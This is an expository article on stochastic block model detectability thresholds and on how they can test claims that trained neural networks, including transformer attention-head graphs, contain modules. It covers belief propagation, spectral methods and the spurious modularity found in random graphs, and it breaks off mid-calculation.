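# Stochastic block model detectability thresholds as a test of claimed modules in trained neural networks

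## What a claim about modules in a neural network says

A neural network consists of many simple numerical units joined by weights, which are numbers that training adjusts until the network performs its task. Training produces millions or billions of weights but no description of how they are organised, so researchers look for parts within the trained network. A *module* is a set of units with strong connections among themselves and weak connections to the rest of the network. A *circuit* is a subset of units and connections that carries out one particular behaviour, and two circuits may share units. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) point out in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* that modules are useful in practice because an engineer can inspect them one at a time and then combine what they have learned about each.

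Physicists, probabilists and computer scientists have studied a similar-sounding problem, recovering the hidden groups built into a random graph called a *stochastic block model*. Such a model has a sharp *detectability threshold*, a level of signal below which no method can recover the groups, or no known fast method can. This threshold might help check whether claimed modules in a neural network are really there to find. That depends on what the claim means, and the check requires someone to choose a graph first.

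### From weights to a graph

A graph is a set of nodes with edges between some pairs of them, and the edges may have strengths. For a plain image classifier, Filan and colleagues make every neuron a node and put an edge between neurons in adjacent layers, with the absolute value of the weight as its strength. The graph therefore doesn't distinguish connections that excite from connections that suppress. It also leaves out the biases (constants added to each neuron's input). In convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image, the nodes are channels, the separate feature maps that a layer produces. The strength of the edge between two channels is the sum of the absolute values of the filter weights that connect them.

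Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, are harder to represent as a graph because the parts worth naming are mostly not directly connected. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe each token (a word or piece of a word) as having a running vector, the *residual stream*, which is the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all layers so far. Every layer takes a linear projection of that vector as input and adds its own output back in. An *attention head* is a component that moves information from one token's stream to another's. The heads in a layer run independently in parallel, and their outputs are summed. GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so a graph of its heads has 144 nodes. The same graph for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024.

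Since everything in the stream is a sum, one can multiply the matrix through which an early head adds its output by the matrix through which a later head takes its input. The product measures how much of the early head's output can reach the later one. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, turns it into an edge strength called the coupling coefficient:

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

Here W is the earlier component's output matrix, R is the later component's input matrix, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. C lies between 0 and 1. If one of the two matrices is rotated at random, C² averages exactly one over the width of the stream (1/768 in GPT-2 Small), which is its chance level.

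*Transformer Connectomics* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses products of the same kind but does not divide by the two norms, so a head with large matrices gets strong edges everywhere. It also builds an activity graph on the same heads by running text through the model, recording the size of each head's output at every token, and correlating the heads pair by pair. The weight graph has no edges inside a layer, because heads in the same layer cannot feed one another, while the activity graph has strong ones there, because those heads all receive the same stream. Across the pairs that do have an edge in the weight graph, the correlation between the two kinds of strength is +0.075 in Llama-3.1-8B, −0.03 in GPT-2 Small and 0.00 in Pythia-160M, a small research model. The correlation varies somewhat with depth, reaching 0.40 in Pythia's earliest layers, but a module in one graph need not be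 a module in the other. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) also builds two graphs on one set of heads, using two interaction scores, and finds more community structure in one than in the other.

Neither weights nor activity gives the correct graph. Wang states that a weight graph shows the connections a model permits but not the signals that pass along them. Li and colleagues warn that correlated activity cannot distinguish a direct interaction from a shared input. A claim that a network has modules is therefore incomplete unless it defines the edges.

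### The stochastic block model

A stochastic block model generates a graph by assigning each of n nodes at random to one of q groups, then joining each pair of nodes with probability a/n if they share a group and b/n if they do not. The hidden assignment is called the *planted partition*. *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks* (2016) explains that this term applies to synthetic networks, where someone placed the links according to the groups.

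Dividing by n keeps the graph sparse, so the number of edges per node stays put as the graph grows. A node has on average a/q neighbours in its own group and b/q in each of the others, which makes the mean number of edges per node

d = (a + (q − 1)b) / q

The *signal strength* is

λ = (a − b) / (a + (q − 1)b)

Moore (2017), in *The Computer Science and Physics of Community Detection*, interprets λ as a probability in the usual case where a is larger than b. With probability λ, a node's neighbour has a copy of the node's group label, and with probability 1 − λ it has a label drawn at random from all q, as if the edge between them were not there.

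Six nodes are enough to see this by hand. Let q = 2, a = 5 and b = 1, with nodes 1, 2 and 3 in one group and 4, 5 and 6 in the other. Each of the six pairs inside a group gets an edge with probability 5/6, and each of the nine pairs across gets one with probability 1/6. Suppose the draw produces all six inside edges and a single crossing edge, between 3 and 4. The graph is then two triangles with a bridge. The formulas give d = 3 and λ = 2/3, so a neighbour shares a node's group with probability 2/3 + 1/6 = 5/6. (They assume large n. With six nodes the expected number of edges per node is really about 2.2, because a node cannot be its own neighbour.)

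Someone who sees only the edges might guess that the groups are {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}. The *overlap* between a guess and the planted partition is the share of nodes with the right label. Group names are arbitrary, so the overlap uses whichever naming gives the highest share. For this guess it is 5/6. In a large graph, blind guessing gives an overlap of 1/q. In this tiny graph, flipping a coin for each node gives about 0.66 on average because the overlap uses the most favourable naming, which is one reason the theory lets n go to infinity.

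An analysis of such a graph can have three goals. *Exact recovery* means labelling every node correctly. This is impossible in a sparse graph, because some nodes have no edges to show which group they belong to; d has to grow at least as fast as the logarithm of n. *Weak recovery* means finding a grouping whose overlap exceeds 1/q by some fixed margin. *Detection* means telling whether the graph came from the block model or from a random graph with the same d and no groups, without having to label any nodes. *Community Detection and Stochastic Block Models* (Abbe, 2018) instead uses "detection" as another name for weak recovery and calls the yes-or-no test "distinguishability".

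Exact recovery implies weak recovery, which implies detection, but the converses do not hold in general. *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* (Li, 2026), a mathematical paper unrelated to the connectomics work, gives a counterexample in which the number of groups, q, grows with n. Counting triangles then distinguishes the block model from a random graph almost surely, for any fixed d and any fixed λ above zero. A groupless random graph has about d³/6 triangles, while the block model has about (d³/6)(1 + (q − 1)λ³), and the extra term grows with q however weak the signal on each edge. Yet if dλ² is below 1 (the Kesten–Stigum threshold) and q grows slowly enough, the evidence suggests that no fast algorithm can tell which nodes belong together, even though the triangle count reveals that groups exist.

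### Scoring a partition

Researchers score a proposed grouping of a trained network by whether the network's edges fall within or between groups. They cannot compute the grouping's overlap with a planted partition, because a trained network has none.

*Modularity* is the share of edge weight inside groups minus the share one would expect from the nodes' degrees alone, a node's degree being the total strength of its edges. *Community detection in graphs* (2009) writes it as a sum over groups:

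Q = Σ [ w/m − (K/2m)² ]

In each term, w is the edge weight inside the group and K is the sum of its nodes' degrees, while m is the total edge weight of the graph. The subtraction is important because, as *Modularity and community structure in networks* argues, counting edges alone is a poor measure of community structure, and what matters is a "statistically surprising arrangement of edges". For the two triangles, Q = 6/7 − (1/4 + 1/4), or about 0.36. The mistaken guess {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6} gets 0.12.

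The *normalised cut* takes, for each group, the share of its edge weight that leaves it, and adds up the shares:

Ncut = Σ (weight leaving the group) / K

Low values mean well-separated groups. The triangles score 1/7 + 1/7, about 0.29, and the mistaken guess scores 0.70. In *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, von Luxburg (2007) interprets the score for two groups as the chance that a walker following edges at random steps out of the first group, plus the chance of stepping out of the second. Her general formula includes a factor of one half that the one Filan and colleagues use does not, so numbers from different papers may not be comparable. Scores also depend on the number of groups. In a dense graph with no structure, q equal groups score about q − 1, so a value of 10 is about what an unstructured graph would give for eleven groups, and only slightly better than that for twelve.

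Finding the grouping with the lowest normalised cut is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known that works on every graph. *Spectral clustering* solves an easier problem with continuous numbers in place of group labels. It uses the matrix

L = I − D⁻¹A

where I is the identity matrix, A holds the edge strengths and D has the degrees on its diagonal. To get k groups, one computes the k eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues, treats each node's k entries as its coordinates, and groups nearby points with k-means, a standard algorithm that gathers points around k centres. For the two triangles the first eigenvector is constant, and the second assigns the nodes the values 1, 1, 0.59, −0.59, −1, −1. The sign gives the planted groups, and the two nodes on the bridge sit closest to zero. The shortcut has no guarantee of quality. von Luxburg describes a family of ladder-shaped graphs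 on which an unnormalised variant always cuts the wrong way, with an error that grows with the size of the ladder. And spectral clustering returns k groups from any graph it is run on, including one with no groups at all.

### Three claims in one sentence

"This network has modules" might mean only that *the graph differs from a null model*, the structureless graph used for comparison. A good modularity score alone doesn't show this, because even random graphs often have high modularity, as Moore notes. The score has to beat the scores of comparable graphs, so the result depends on which graphs count as comparable. Filan and colleagues shuffle the weights within each layer and cluster the shuffled networks, so that a skewed distribution of weights cannot produce the result by itself. Li and colleagues rewire their activity graph while preserving degrees. A network could differ from one of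 these null models but not from the other.

A stronger reading is that *a particular partition is recoverable*, meaning that these groups, with these members, reflect something in the graph that an independent analysis would also find. The triangle-counting example shows that a graph can differ from its null model even when the partition can't be recovered in practice. A trained network has no true partition to recover, so the claim has to be restated for it. The obvious substitute is agreement between repeated runs or between different algorithms, but this is imperfect because two runs can agree on an artefact.

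Most readers probably take a claim about modules to mean that the parts do different jobs. That is a claim about behaviour, whereas Filan and colleagues say that their definition refers only to the learned weights, not to the data or the activations. The usual evidence that parts do different jobs is ablation, which means removing or freezing units to see what the network can no longer do. Inferring jobs from connections is risky in other fields too. *Community detection in networks* (2014) compared groups found from links with the recorded classes of nodes in a collection of real networks, and its results cast doubt on whether links alone reveal such classes.

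Earlier researchers had used interventions to sort 26 attention heads in GPT-2 Small into seven roles in a circuit that identifies the indirect object of a sentence. Li and colleagues compared those roles with the communities in their activity graphs, using a measure that runs from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). They got 0.37 to 0.41, compared with an average of about 0.17 for shuffled role labels. The communities therefore carry some information about the heads' roles, but not enough to work out the roles from the communities alone.

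Abbe works through an example outside machine learning where all three claims are well supported. The data are 1,222 American political blogs from 2004 and the links between them. Fitting a two-group block model gives a dλ² of about 18, far above the threshold of 1, and good algorithms split the blogs into two groups that match their recorded political leanings about 95% of the time. Abbe notes that a value of 18 means the groups should be easy to find if the block model is right, but does not establish that the model is right. The value also does not show that the groups are political; the evidence for that comes from people who had recorded each blog's leaning.

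A trained network is a harder case because its weights come from gradient descent rather than a draw from a block model, its graph is often dense, and the true groups are usually unknown. The question is which of the three claims, if any, a detectability threshold can still support or refute.

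## Two equal groups in a sparse graph: where the threshold comes from

The simplest block model has two groups of about equal size and a mean number of edges per node, d, that stays fixed as the graph grows. Mathematicians have proved that this model has a threshold at dλ² = 1. Above it, a fast algorithm finds a grouping that is better than chance, while at or below it no algorithm can, however long it runs. In terms of the edge rates a and b, the condition for doing better than chance is (a − b)² > 2(a + b).

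If d = 10, λ must exceed 1/√10, or 0.316. With two groups, a share (1 + λ)/2 of the edges stays inside a group, so about 66% of a node's edges have to lead to its own group. If only 60% do, λ is 0.2 and dλ² is 0.4, and nobody can find the groups from the edges alone, even though the planted groups shaped those edges. The required share falls as nodes have more edges, from 79% at d = 3 to 55% at d = 100. The six-node example with a = 5 and b = 1 came from a model with dλ² = 4/3, slightly above the threshold of 1.

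Both groups have the same mean degree here, which is the hard case. If nodes in one group had more edges on average, we could guess each node's group better than chance from its degree alone.

The same condition comes out of three calculations that look quite different at first.

### Labels copied down a tree

Kesten and Stigum found the condition in 1966, in a problem about branching processes. The root of a tree has a label, +1 or −1. Each node has d children on average, and each child copies its parent's label with probability λ and otherwise draws one at random. The task is to guess the root's label from only the labels k generations down.

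A single descendant is poor evidence, because the label reaches it through an unbroken chain of copies with probability only λᵏ. But there are about dᵏ descendants. If one adds up their labels, the expected total is (dλ)ᵏ times the root's label. If the errors were independent, the random variation in the total would be about the square root of dᵏ, and the ratio of signal to noise would be

(dλ)ᵏ / √(dᵏ) = (dλ²)^(k/2)

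This shrinks to nothing if dλ² is below 1. Above 1 it grows without limit, which is too good to be true: cousins share ancestors, so one early error spoils many labels at once. Ghandali (2026), in *Slow Beats Fast at the Kesten-Stigum Threshold*, allows for this and gets, with r = dλ²,

(signal/noise)² ≈ rᵏ(r − 1) / (rᵏ − 1)

With d = 10 and λ = 0.4, r is 1.6. The squared ratio falls from 1.6 after one generation to 0.61 after ten, then stays close to 0.6. If λ is 0.3 instead, r is 0.9. The squared ratio then falls from 0.9 after one generation to 0.05 after ten, and keeps falling.

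Evans, Kenyon, Peres and Schulman proved in 2000 that, with two labels and below the threshold, no function of a generation's labels can guess the root better than chance in the limit of distant generations. In Abbe's account of the argument, the information a whole generation gives about the root is at most the sum of the information from each member. Each of the dᵏ members gives an amount of order λ²ᵏ, so the total is at most of order (dλ²)ᵏ, which vanishes below the threshold. Bounding the information by this sum is valid for two symmetric labels but not in general, and with five or more groups it is possible to do better than chance below the Kesten–Stigum threshold.

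A sparse random graph looks like a tree from close up. In a search outwards from any node, two branches are unlikely to meet until the search has reached roughly √n nodes. Within that range, the labels behave as they do in the branching process.

The impossibility result carries over from the tree to the graph almost directly. Below the threshold, even the true labels of all the nodes at the rim of such a neighbourhood would give no useful information about the node at the centre, and an algorithm has far less to work with. Proving that detection is possible above the threshold is harder. The rim labels would help there, but an algorithm doesn't have them, so it must infer the labels from the graph alone.

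### Belief propagation

*Belief propagation* is an algorithm that tries to do this. For every edge it keeps two numbers, or messages, one in each direction. The message from node i to node j is the estimated probability that i belongs to a given group, computed as if j were absent. Leaving j out stops a guess about j from coming back to j disguised as fresh evidence. In each round the algorithm recomputes every message from its neighbours:

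ψ(i→j) ∝ e^(−h) ∏ [ b + (a − b) ψ(k→i) ]

The product runs over i's neighbours k other than j, and h is a small correction for the edges that are missing.

If every message equals 1/2, every bracket is the same for both groups, and the next round returns 1/2 everywhere. This is the *uninformative fixed point*, where the messages carry no information about the groups. To see whether it is stable, suppose each message is off by a tiny random amount. To a first approximation, the error in an outgoing message is λ times the sum of the errors in the incoming ones. There are d incoming messages on average, and a sum of d independent errors is typically √d times as large as one of them, so each round multiplies the errors by |λ|√d. If dλ² is below 1, the errors shrink and the messages return to 1/2. If it is above 1, the errors grow until the messages settle into a pattern that reflects the groups.

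Decelle, Krzakala and colleagues (2011), in *Inference and Phase Transitions in the Detection of Modules in Sparse Networks*, located the threshold by this kind of argument. Ghandali has since measured the growth factor on 48 simulated graphs of 50,000 nodes with two or five groups. The runs started from errors of about 10⁻⁸ and lasted 16 rounds. On the 39 graphs with dλ² up to 1.3, the measured factor was within 0.006 of |λ|√d. On all 48, it was above 1 exactly when dλ² was. In the graphs furthest above the threshold, the errors grew somewhat faster than predicted because the part of the error that happens to line up with the true groups had begun to dominate. That part grows by a factor of dλ² per round, which is larger than |λ|√d in those graphs.

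The update rule uses a and b, which are usually unknown. The standard remedy is to guess them, run the algorithm, re-estimate them from its output and repeat. Ghandali tried this on 16 graphs of 20,000 nodes with two or three groups. Starting from a guess of dλ² = 0.5, the estimate of λ never moved, even on graphs well above the threshold, because the messages stay at 1/2 and re-estimating from them returns the same guess. Starting from dλ² = 2.5, the procedure recovered λ to within 0.009 on all eight graphs whose true dλ² was at least 1.3. On the six graphs whose true dλ² was between 0.4 and 0.9, the estimate of dλ² ended between 1.06 and 1.09 regardless of the true value.

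Fitting a block model to data and then checking whether the fitted dλ² exceeds 1 can therefore mislead, because the procedure gives a value slightly above 1 when there are no groups to find. The fitted value of 18 for the political blogs is far above that range.

### An eigenvalue outside the noise

Spectral methods infer the groups from the eigenvectors of a matrix. In a large random graph, most eigenvalues come from randomness alone and fill a continuous range, the *bulk*. A strong enough group structure adds a spectral outlier, an eigenvalue outside the bulk, whose eigenvector indicates which group each node belongs to.

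The obvious matrix to use is the adjacency matrix A, which has a 1 for each edge and a 0 elsewhere. If nodes have many edges, most of its eigenvalues lie in a bulk between −2√d and 2√d, and the groups produce an eigenvalue at dλ + 1/λ. This eigenvalue meets the edge of the bulk exactly when dλ = √d, which is the same condition as before, dλ² = 1.

In a sparse graph this stops working. By chance, some nodes have far more edges than average, and the largest degree grows slowly with n. A hub with k neighbours alone produces an eigenvalue of at least √k, with an eigenvector concentrated on the hub and its surroundings. Massoulié (2013), in *Community detection thresholds and the weak Ramanujan property*, notes that such nodes dominate the spectrum of sparse random graphs. Krzakala, Moore and colleagues show the effect in *Spectral redemption* (2013) with graphs of 4,000 nodes, a = 5 and b = 1.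 The group eigenvalue should be 3.5 and the bulk should end at 3.46. In the actual graphs, the bulk extends past its theoretical edge and hides the group eigenvalue, and the second eigenvector is unrelated to the groups. The problem is worse in larger graphs because they have larger hubs.

The margin in that example is thin, but a stronger signal does not necessarily help. In Ghandali's simulations with d = 3, dλ² = 2 and 50,000 nodes, clustering by adjacency eigenvectors labelled 50.3% of the nodes correctly, compared with 50% for blind guessing and 89.5% for belief propagation.

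According to *Spectral redemption*, the Laplacian, the random-walk matrix and the modularity matrix have qualitatively the same problem. The spectral clustering described earlier, with L = I − D⁻¹A, uses the same eigenvectors as the random-walk matrix, so its failure on a sparse graph doesn't show that the groups are undetectable. Deleting the hubs is a popular fix, but it discards information and can break a sparse graph into pieces. These problems don't arise when the degrees are large enough, and many graphs made from neural network weights are dense.

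Krzakala, Moore and colleagues proposed the *non-backtracking matrix* B as a remedy. Its rows and columns stand for directed edges, so a graph with m edges gives a matrix of size 2m. The entry for the pair (u→v, v→x) is 1 if x differs from u, and all other entries are 0. Powers of B count only walks that never turn straight back, whereas powers of A also count walks that bounce between a hub and its neighbours, which are so numerous that they dominate the count. In a non-backtracking walk, a walker that enters a hub has to leave by a different edge, and one that enters a dead-end branch cannot come out, so these branches add only zero eigenvalues to the spectrum.

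For two equal groups, the largest eigenvalue of B is close to d. The second is close to dλ, because a step outwards from a node leads to d new nodes on average, each of which keeps a fraction λ of the correlation with the node's own label. The bulk of the remaining eigenvalues lies within a circle of radius √d, because a node has about dʳ others at distance r, which limits the typical size of these eigenvalues. The group eigenvalue therefore lies outside the bulk when dλ > √d. With a = 5 and b = 1, d is 3, dλ is 2 and √d is about 1.73, which leaves a wide enough gap between the group eigenvalue and the bulk to use. A node's estimated label is the sign of the sum of the second eigenvector's entries over the edges that point to it.

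This repeats the belief propagation calculation. Near the uninformative fixed point, a round of belief propagation multiplies the errors by λB, apart from a correction that removes the direction of the largest eigenvalue. Each round multiplies random errors by λ√d and the group pattern by dλ². The review *Statistical physics of inference* (2015) reports that clustering with B is nearly as accurate as belief propagation all the way down to the transition.

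B is large and not symmetric, which is inconvenient. Ghandali's simulations use a symmetric relative with one row per node, the *Bethe Hessian*, which for groups of this kind is

H = (d − 1)I − √d A + D

where D again has the degrees on its diagonal. On the graphs where the adjacency matrix scored 50.3%, this one scored 87.6%.

### From conjecture to theorem

Before 2011, researchers mostly assumed that any excess of edges inside groups was enough to detect the groups in a large graph. One standard benchmark had four groups and 16 edges per node, so a node would average 4 neighbours in its own group if edges were placed without regard to group. Researchers expected a good algorithm to succeed whenever that average exceeded 4, and they blamed failures on the algorithm. In *Asymptotic analysis of the stochastic block model for modular networks*, Decelle, Krzakala and colleagues (2011) put the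 limit at 7.

Their argument came from the physics of disordered magnets, and they stressed that many of the results were not rigorous. The best proven result at the time was for a spectral method by Coja-Oghlan, which needed dλ² to exceed a large constant times the logarithm of d. The conjecture replaced this condition with a precise threshold and claimed that no method could work below it.

Mossel, Neeman and Sly (2012) proved the negative half first, in *Reconstruction and Estimation in the Planted Partition Model*, using the tree argument. Their proof covers every dλ² up to and including 1. It concerns deciding whether two nodes are in the same group, which is easier than labelling the graph. Given the entire graph, the probability that they are in the same group tends to 1/2, so an algorithm that sees only the graph can't beat a coin toss.

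The same paper proves that below the threshold the block model is *contiguous* with the groupless random graph of the same mean degree. Two models are contiguous if every property that becomes vanishingly rare in one as n grows also becomes vanishingly rare in the other. If a test for groups almost never misses a block-model graph, then negative results are vanishingly rare in the block model. By contiguity they are also vanishingly rare in groupless graphs, so the test gives a false alarm on nearly every groupless graph. This holds for any test, regardless of how it works or how long it takes.

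It is possible to plant groups in a graph and leave no reliable trace of them. Decelle and colleagues explain this with a thought experiment taken from an earlier proof about graph colouring. A table has a row for every possible graph and a column for every way of splitting the nodes in half. A cell is marked if the graph has the right number of edges within and between the halves. The block model amounts to picking a column at random and then a marked row in that column. The reverse procedure picks a row at random and then a marked column, which means drawing a groupless graph and choosing a split that happens to fit it. If every row had the same number of marks, the two procedures would be identical, and nobody could tell a planted graph from a random one. The rows do differ, so detectability depends on how much they vary.

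Mossel and colleagues answer it by computing the ratio Y of a graph's probability under the block model to its probability under the groupless one. Over groupless graphs Y averages 1. With t = dλ², the average of its square tends to

E[Y²] = e^(−t/2 − t²/4) / √(1 − t)

This is 1.03 at t = 0.5 and 1.65 at t = 0.9, and it becomes infinite at t = 1. As long as it is finite, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how much more likely any event A can be in the block model:

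P(A in the block model) ≤ √( E[Y²] × P(A in the groupless graph) )

So any event that is rare in a graph without groups is also rare in a graph with them. Proving the converse takes more work and uses the number of short cycles. Banks, Moore and colleagues later extended the method to more than two groups in *Information-theoretic thresholds for community detection in sparse networks* (2016) and showed that a bound of this type rules out both detection and recovery.

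The inequality implies that at dλ² = 0.9, a test with a 1% false alarm rate on large groupless graphs can detect at most about 13% of the graphs with groups. Contiguous models can still differ, so a graph slightly below the threshold can contain weak evidence of its groups. With d = 10 and λ = 0.3, for example, the groups add 4.5 triangles on average to a count of about 167, but that count varies by about 13 from graph to graph even without groups.

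Above the threshold, the groups can be detected by counting longer cycles. Mossel and colleagues show that the number of cycles of length k averages (dᵏ + (dλ)ᵏ)/2k, where the second term is due to the groups. That excess equals (dλ²)^(k/2)/√(2k) standard deviations of the count in a graph without groups. With λ = 0.4, it rises from 0.8 standard deviations for triangles to 2.3 for cycles of length ten, and it keeps rising for longer cycles. With λ = 0.3, it falls from 0.35 to 0.13 over the same range. Above the threshold, cycle counts also provide estimates of a and b, which no method can estimate reliably below it.

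Counting cycles doesn't label the nodes, but two independent proofs that a fast algorithm can label them appeared in November 2013. Massoulié used a matrix that counts self-avoiding walks, which never visit a node twice, between each pair of nodes. *A Proof Of The Block Model Threshold Conjecture* (Mossel, Neeman and Sly, 2013) used weighted counts of non-backtracking walks, and its algorithm's running time grows as n log² n, only slightly faster than the graph. Both relied on walks whose length grows like log n, which is long enough for many pieces of weak evidence to add up. Neither algorithm was meant for practical use. Mossel and colleagues never implemented theirs, and they say the proof needs a very large constant in the running time.

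They had also tried and failed to prove that the simpler method using the matrix B works. Bordenave, Lelarge and Massoulié proved it in *Non-backtracking spectrum of random graphs* (2015). Banerjee's *Contiguity and non-reconstruction results for planted partition models* (2016) extended the impossibility results to graphs whose degrees grow with n, so those results do not depend on the graph being very sparse.

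In the earlier triangle example, detection was easy although recovery appeared to be out of reach. Mossel, Sly and Sohn proved in *Weak Recovery, Hypothesis Testing, and Mutual Information in Stochastic Block Models* (2025) that in the standard sparse model, by contrast, recovery is possible if and only if detection is, ignoring computing time and except exactly at the critical point. They also showed that when reliable detection is impossible, an efficient test built from simple polynomials in the graph's edges uses the remaining weak evidence as well as any test could.

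### What happens in a finite graph

All these theorems describe the limit of infinitely large graphs. In a finite graph the transition is gradual. Young, Desrosiers and colleagues (2017), in *Finite-size analysis of the detectability limit of the stochastic block model*, argue that detectability should then be judged for individual graphs rather than for parameter values. Their criterion compares a graph's probability under the block model, given the planted partition, with its probability under a groupless model of the same density. If the graph is more probable under the groupless model, even someone who knows the planted partition would find no support for it in the edges. The result can differ between two graphs drawn with the same a and b. Averaged over all the graphs that a finite block model generates, the criterion always favours the block model, so there is no sharp undetectable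 region like the one in the infinite limit.

Ghandali's simulations show how the blurring fades as graphs grow. They include networks of up to 300,000 nodes, but the largest ones have many small communities. The two-group runs stop at 200,000. With d = 3, the Bethe Hessian method labelled the following shares of nodes correctly, averaged over two to four graphs per entry:

| dλ² | 12,500 nodes | 50,000 nodes | 200,000 nodes |
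|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.533 | 0.522 | 0.514 |
| 0.95 | 0.567 | 0.549 | 0.519 |
| 1.00 | 0.569 | 0.550 | 0.552 |
| 1.10 | 0.624 | 0.611 | 0.614 |
| 1.20 | 0.680 | 0.660 | 0.668 |

As the graph grows, the scores drift towards 0.5 below the threshold and stay about the same above it. At the threshold the limit is also 0.5, but the scores approach it so slowly that they look similar at all three sizes. At 12,500 nodes, scores for the same parameters differed by up to 0.09 between graphs, and one belief propagation run at dλ² = 1.1 was still stuck at the uninformative fixed point after 1,500 rounds.

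The table also shows that a third of the labels are still wrong just above the threshold, at dλ² = 1.2. Belief propagation, which is about as good as any method here, got 80% of the labels right at dλ² = 1.5 and just under 90% at 2. The theorem guarantees only that the result beats chance by some fixed margin, with nearly perfect labels when dλ² is very large.

The tree calculation suggests why small graphs blur the transition. After one generation the squared signal-to-noise ratio is dλ², which passes smoothly through 1 as it rises from 0.9 to 1.1. The sharp difference appears only after many generations, which only a very large graph can hold. With d = 3 and 200,000 nodes, a search reaches √n nodes after five or six steps. In a graph of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads with ten edges per head, it reaches √n nodes after about one step.

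The theory can still be useful for small graphs. Decelle and colleagues ran the four-group benchmark at its usual size of 128 nodes and found that finite-size effects were not very strong and that belief propagation stayed reasonably close to the exact answer despite the many short loops. But in a graph of a few hundred nodes, a dλ² of 0.9 is hard to distinguish from one of 1.2 in practice, so the threshold is informative mainly when dλ² is several times larger or smaller than 1.

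## A random graph with no groups, in which algorithms still find them

In the threshold formula, λ describes a partition fixed before any edges are drawn. A researcher with a real graph has only the edges, and usually runs an algorithm that searches for the best-scoring partition. Such a search returns groups even when the graph has none. *Emergence of network communities driven by local rules* (2025) tested such searches on networks from several generative models and on randomised copies of them. Maximising modularity gave at least two communities in every network with ten or more nodes, original or randomised.

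### How high a random graph can score

Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral (2004), in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, explained the effect by counting partitions. Their example is a random graph of 200 nodes in which each pair has a 2% chance of an edge, which makes about 400 edges. A random division of the nodes into seven equal groups leaves about 8 edges inside each group. But there are so many ways to make seven groups that one of them typically has about 36 edges inside each group. That partition has a modularity of 7 × 36/400 − 1/7, or about 0.49, even though the edges were placed at random. Some earlier papers had inferred from high modularity that evolution must favour modules in biological networks, but Guimerà and colleagues pointed out that this inference assumes random graphs have low modularity.

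Reichardt and Bornholdt (2006), in *When are networks truly modular?*, turned the effect into a formula. Physicists had already estimated how few edges one has to cut to divide a random graph into q equal parts, by treating the problem as a search for the lowest energy of a disordered magnet. Fewer cut edges mean more edges inside groups, so the same estimate gives the highest modularity:

Q ≈ 0.97 √((1 − p) / (pn))

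Here p is the probability of an edge between any two nodes, and pn is essentially the mean degree d. In a sparse graph the formula reduces to 0.97/√d, which is 0.31 at d = 10 and 0.10 at d = 100. The constant 0.97 is for five groups, the number that gives the highest score in the calculation. A random graph the size of GPT-2 Small's head graph, with 144 nodes and a mean degree of 10, should reach a score of about 0.30.

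The formula is a prediction from physics, but McDiarmid and Skerman (2019), in *Modularity of Erdős-Rényi random graphs*, proved that its dependence on d is right. If d is at least 1 and p stays bounded below 1, the highest modularity of a large random graph almost always lies between two constant multiples of 1/√d. This rules out the estimate by Guimerà and colleagues that it falls as d^(−2/3). McDiarmid and Skerman did not prove the constant 0.97, but they showed that for sparse graphs the constant is at least 0.668.

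A random graph's score depends on how unequal its degrees are. *Partitioning and modularity of graphs with arbitrary degree distribution* reports simulations in which the score is proportional to the average of the square roots of the degrees, divided by the average degree, a ratio that is never more than 1/√d. But a very sparse graph with hubs can score much higher than either formula suggests. In *Descriptive vs. inferential community detection in networks*, Peixoto (2021) takes 13 nodes with 20 edges each and 230 nodes with one edge each, and joins the loose ends at random. Most community detection methods split the result into 13 groups, one around each hub, with 13 of the 245 edges running between groups. This split has a modularity of about 0.87, compared with 0.68 from Reichardt and Bornholdt's formula. When Peixoto joins the loose ends at random again, the new groups are unrelated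 to the old ones.

To decide whether this matters, Peixoto asks whether the conclusions would be any less useful if the graph turned out to be completely random. An engineer who wants to spread a neural network over several processors could still use the 13 groups, because few connections cross between them. But the groups wouldn't support a researcher's claim that training organised the network into modules.

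A low score does not rule out real groups either. Reichardt and Bornholdt calculated that a random graph with the size and density of the four-group benchmark should score 0.23 to 0.26, and that the planted partition scores more than that only if a node has about 8 or more neighbours in its own group. They concluded that weaker groups could not be recovered reliably. But the threshold for large graphs is at 7 such neighbours, where the planted partition scores only 0.19. Between 7 and about 8 such neighbours, real groups are recoverable even though they score lower than accidental groups in a random graph.

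### The Kesten–Stigum number of a fitted partition

It is tempting to take a fitted partition, count the share of edges inside its groups, solve for λ and check whether dλ² exceeds 1. In a graph with no groups, this check gives the wrong answer. The calculation below is this text's own, and it assumes two equal groups, a large graph and a large d. It needs one known constant. Dembo, Montanari and Sen (2015), in *Extremal Cuts of Sparse Random Graphs*, proved that the fewest edges one can cut to divide a random graph into equal halves is close to

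n (d/4 − P√d/2), with P ≈ 0.7632

The graph has nd/2 edges in total. Dividing by this number gives the share of edges that the best bisection cuts, and the rest are inside the halves:

share inside = 1/2 + P/√d

Each half has about half of the total degree, so modularity subtracts 1/2:

Q = P/√d ≈ 0.763/√d

In a block model with two groups, the share of edges inside is (1 + λ)/2. Setting this equal to the share above gives the apparent signal strength:

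λ = 2P/√d ≈ 1.53/√d

Squaring it and multiplying by d gives the apparent Kesten–Stigum number:

dλ² = 4P² ≈ 2.33

The mean degree d cancels, so under these assumptions the graph's best bisection appears to be well above the threshold however dense the graph is. The normalised cut is misleading in the same way, since it is 1 − 1.53/√d for this bisection and would be about 1 for a random one.

Suppose a random graph has 10,000 nodes and d = 10, so it has 50,000 edges. A bisection chosen in advance cuts about 25,000 of them, with a standard deviation of 112. The best bisection cuts only about 12,900, which is 108 standard deviations fewer. It leaves 74% of the edges within its two halves, whereas real groups at this density are detectable once 66% of the edges fall within them. The gap is this large because there are nearly 2ⁿ bisections to choose from. If they all cut edges independently, the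 best would be about √(2n ln 2) standard deviations below the mean, or 118 here. The actual figure of 108 is a little lower because similar bisections cut many of the same edges.

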